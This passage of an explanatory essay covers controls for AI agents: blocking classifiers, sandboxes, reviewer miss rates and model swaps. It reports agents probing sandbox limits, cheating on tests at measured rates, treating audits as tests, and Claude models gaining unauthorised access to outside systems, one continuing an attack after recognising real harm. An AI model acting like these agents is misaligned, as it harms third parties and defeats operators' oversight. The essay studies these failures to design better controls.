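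The harness can also end the task instead of letting the model choose what to do next. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment. It blocks a flagged action before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person, so the model gets no second attempt. This is reasonable when an agent tests the limits of its sandbox, but it would be a poor response to an ordinary refund request above $100, because most agents that make one only need to be told about the manager. The shop could instead end the run after a third refusal on the same order and give the ticket to a clerk.

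### A new model under the same controls

The shop will replace its model from time to time, perhaps with a cheaper one. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley et al., 2015) describes the principle "Changing Anything Changes Everything" for systems that learn from many input signals at once. If an engineer changes one signal, the system may weight all the others differently, so nobody can improve one part in isolation. Replacing an agent's model is an even more drastic change, because the model makes every decision the controls have to deal with.

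The guarantee about P doesn't change. The mix of requests reaching the check does, and Gray Swan's tests show how large the difference can be. Each model faced the same 25 scenarios:

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
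| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The uncertainty range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order of neighbouring models may be due to chance. The gap between the top and bottom models is far too large for that. Gray Swan describes the scenarios as ordinary tasks, but they are not a shop's real support tickets, so a refund agent's rate may be quite different. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but also sells private ones to AI developers.

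A sound sandbox can hide differences in how often models attempt forbidden actions. Suppose one model tries to read files outside its sandbox in 30% of tasks and another does so in 2%. The sandbox blocks both, so an operator who looked only at successful accesses would see no difference between them. The operator would discover the difference only from a log of refused attempts, or after a misconfigured sandbox let some attempts succeed.

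Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are one model with different safeguards, so Gray Swan's 4.1% for Fable 5.2 is also evidence about Mythos 5.2. That figure is not the model's general rate of misbehaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts showed signs of Mythos 5.2 treating the situation as a test and acting on it, which makes any measured rate harder to carry over to ordinary use.

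An upgrade can also improve one kind of behaviour and worsen another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model resisted prompt injection at least as well as Opus 5 in every test. But it also reports that, as an agent without the usual additional safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. A shop worried about hostile text in tickets would welcome this upgrade, but a company worried about misuse by its own users would need to recheck its controls.

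*Overview* reports that destructive actions fell from 25% to 0.8% over two generations of models, a factor of about 31, but that the more capable model can do more damage when it does go wrong. If its average mistake did more than about 31 times as much damage, the expected loss would rise despite the lower rate. Limiting the damage from each mistake is therefore still useful with a better model.

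The controls may need adjusting after the shop swaps models. An activation probe reads the internal numbers of one model, so the shop has to train a new probe. A model that asks for approval twice as often will add to the managers' approval fatigue. The threshold on the outgoing email filter may have been suited to the old model's style. The policy stays the same through all of this, and the shop could easily miss these problems if it tests only whether the check still refuses $240.

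### Multiplying attempt rates by miss rates

Where no exact rule exists, the shop depends on the model to propose few wrong actions and on a filter or learned reviewer to catch some of those it does propose. Multiplying the two error rates gives the rate of uncaught errors only if the reviewer's miss rate holds for the wrong actions this model proposes. Under that assumption, if the model proposes a wrong refund on 2% of tickets and the reviewer misses 10% of wrong refunds, 0.2% of tickets end in a wrong refund, or 20 in 10,000.

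This is correct only if the two errors are independent. Suppose that 500 of the 10,000 tickets are misleading, with a plausible story or a doctored photograph, and that these fool the reviewer more often as well as the model:

| | Ordinary tickets | Misleading tickets | All tickets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tickets | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Model proposes a wrong refund | 1% (95) | 21% (105) | 2% (200) |
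| Reviewer's miss rate | 8% | 48% | 10% on average |
| Wrong refunds paid | 7.6 | 50.4 | 58 |

The averages are still 2% and 10%, but the shop pays 58 wrong refunds, nearly three times as many as expected. The general formula is

```
share of tickets with a wrong refund = a · m*
```

where a is the rate at which the model proposes wrong refunds and m* is the reviewer's miss rate on the wrong refunds that this model actually proposes. Here m* is 58 out of 200, or 29%. The 10% comes from testing the reviewer on wrong refunds spread evenly over all the tickets, which is how a careful developer might build a test set.

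An attacker can make this worse by submitting more misleading tickets, even if the error rates for each kind of ticket stay the same. If misleading tickets rise from 5% to 20% of the total, wrong refunds rise from 58 to 208.

A better model may also help less than its attempt rate suggests. A replacement that never makes a mistake on ordinary tickets but is as easy to mislead as the old model would propose 105 wrong refunds instead of 200, a drop of nearly half. The shop would still pay about 50 of them, only 13% fewer than before, because the reviewer was already catching most of the mistakes the new model avoids.

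The reviewer and the agent are more likely to err on the same cases when they have much in common, such as the same developer and the same ticket to read. Claude Code removes one shared cause of error by withholding tool results from its reviewer. A fixed rule avoids the problem for the actions it covers. A rule that blocks unapproved refunds above $100 catches all of them, whether the ticket is ordinary or misleading, so none go through however often the model tries.

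### Are external limits enough?

Some engineers think that fixed limits outside the model are enough to prevent the worst outcomes. Brooker's case for putting the agent in a box with one opening and Baracaldo's objection to "Pretty Please" enforcement are both examples. The worst outcomes for a company, such as an empty bank account or a deleted database, tend to be few and easy to describe, so somebody can write a rule against each. Nobody has to predict what the model will do, and the rule will still hold when the company changes models or an attacker finds a new phrase. On this view, the company can treat the remaining mistakes inside P as a business cost, as it would a new clerk's mistakes.

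Others argue that an agent also needs trained judgement, because nobody can list everything it should leave alone. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan quoted by Faisal, wants to know that "there is reasonable alignment in there by default". His company sells tests for this, but the argument doesn't depend on who makes it. The build-cache agent had permission to delete files, and the agents in the UK test had permission to use the internet. In both cases, only better judgement or a narrower permission would have prevented the harm, and the operators hadn't foreseen that the permission needed to be narrower.

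Each side can find support in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which examines four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened during hacking exercises built by the same partner. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected. A working network block would have prevented all four incidents whatever the models did, but the operators believed they already had one.

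Trained judgement did not reliably make up for the missing block. Anthropic found that the models never strayed from the exercise they had been given, did not try to hide what they had done, and in some cases tried to stop the task. But when researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm and still attacked the systems. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out an attack.

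It is also hard to tell how rare such failures are. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a group that contained the fourth incident. A wider search covered about 481 million transcripts, with Claude reviewing 9.2 million of them in a second scan, and found nothing else as severe. Dividing 4 by 481 million would give a misleadingly low rate, since most of those runs probably gave the model no opportunity to do anything similar. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored, which could still mean nearly 100 per million. It says the model took these actions to complete the user's task, not to pursue a goal of its own.

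Anthropic relies on both kinds of protection. Its *Risk Report* (2026) argues separately that its models' known faults will do little harm and that sandboxes, blocking classifiers and other measures are likely to prevent a catastrophe if the models misbehave. For faults that are both unknown and widespread, it calls prevention only "somewhat likely". Multiplying the two protections' chances of failure as if they were independent would be a mistake here too, because a model that misbehaves in ways its developers haven't noticed may also do so in ways their classifiers haven't learned to recognise.

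The disagreement depends largely on whether the most important harm can be defined using the information available to a check. The shop's financial losses can be, and a ceiling on unapproved refunds does more to prevent a ruinous loss than any improvement in the model. The shop should keep that ceiling even if the model has a good record. For an agent with a web browser or a shell, there is no obvious limit to the possible harms, so the case for trained judgement is much stronger. Even there, judgement can only lower the rate of harm, and the operator needs narrower permissions to limit how bad one mistake can be.
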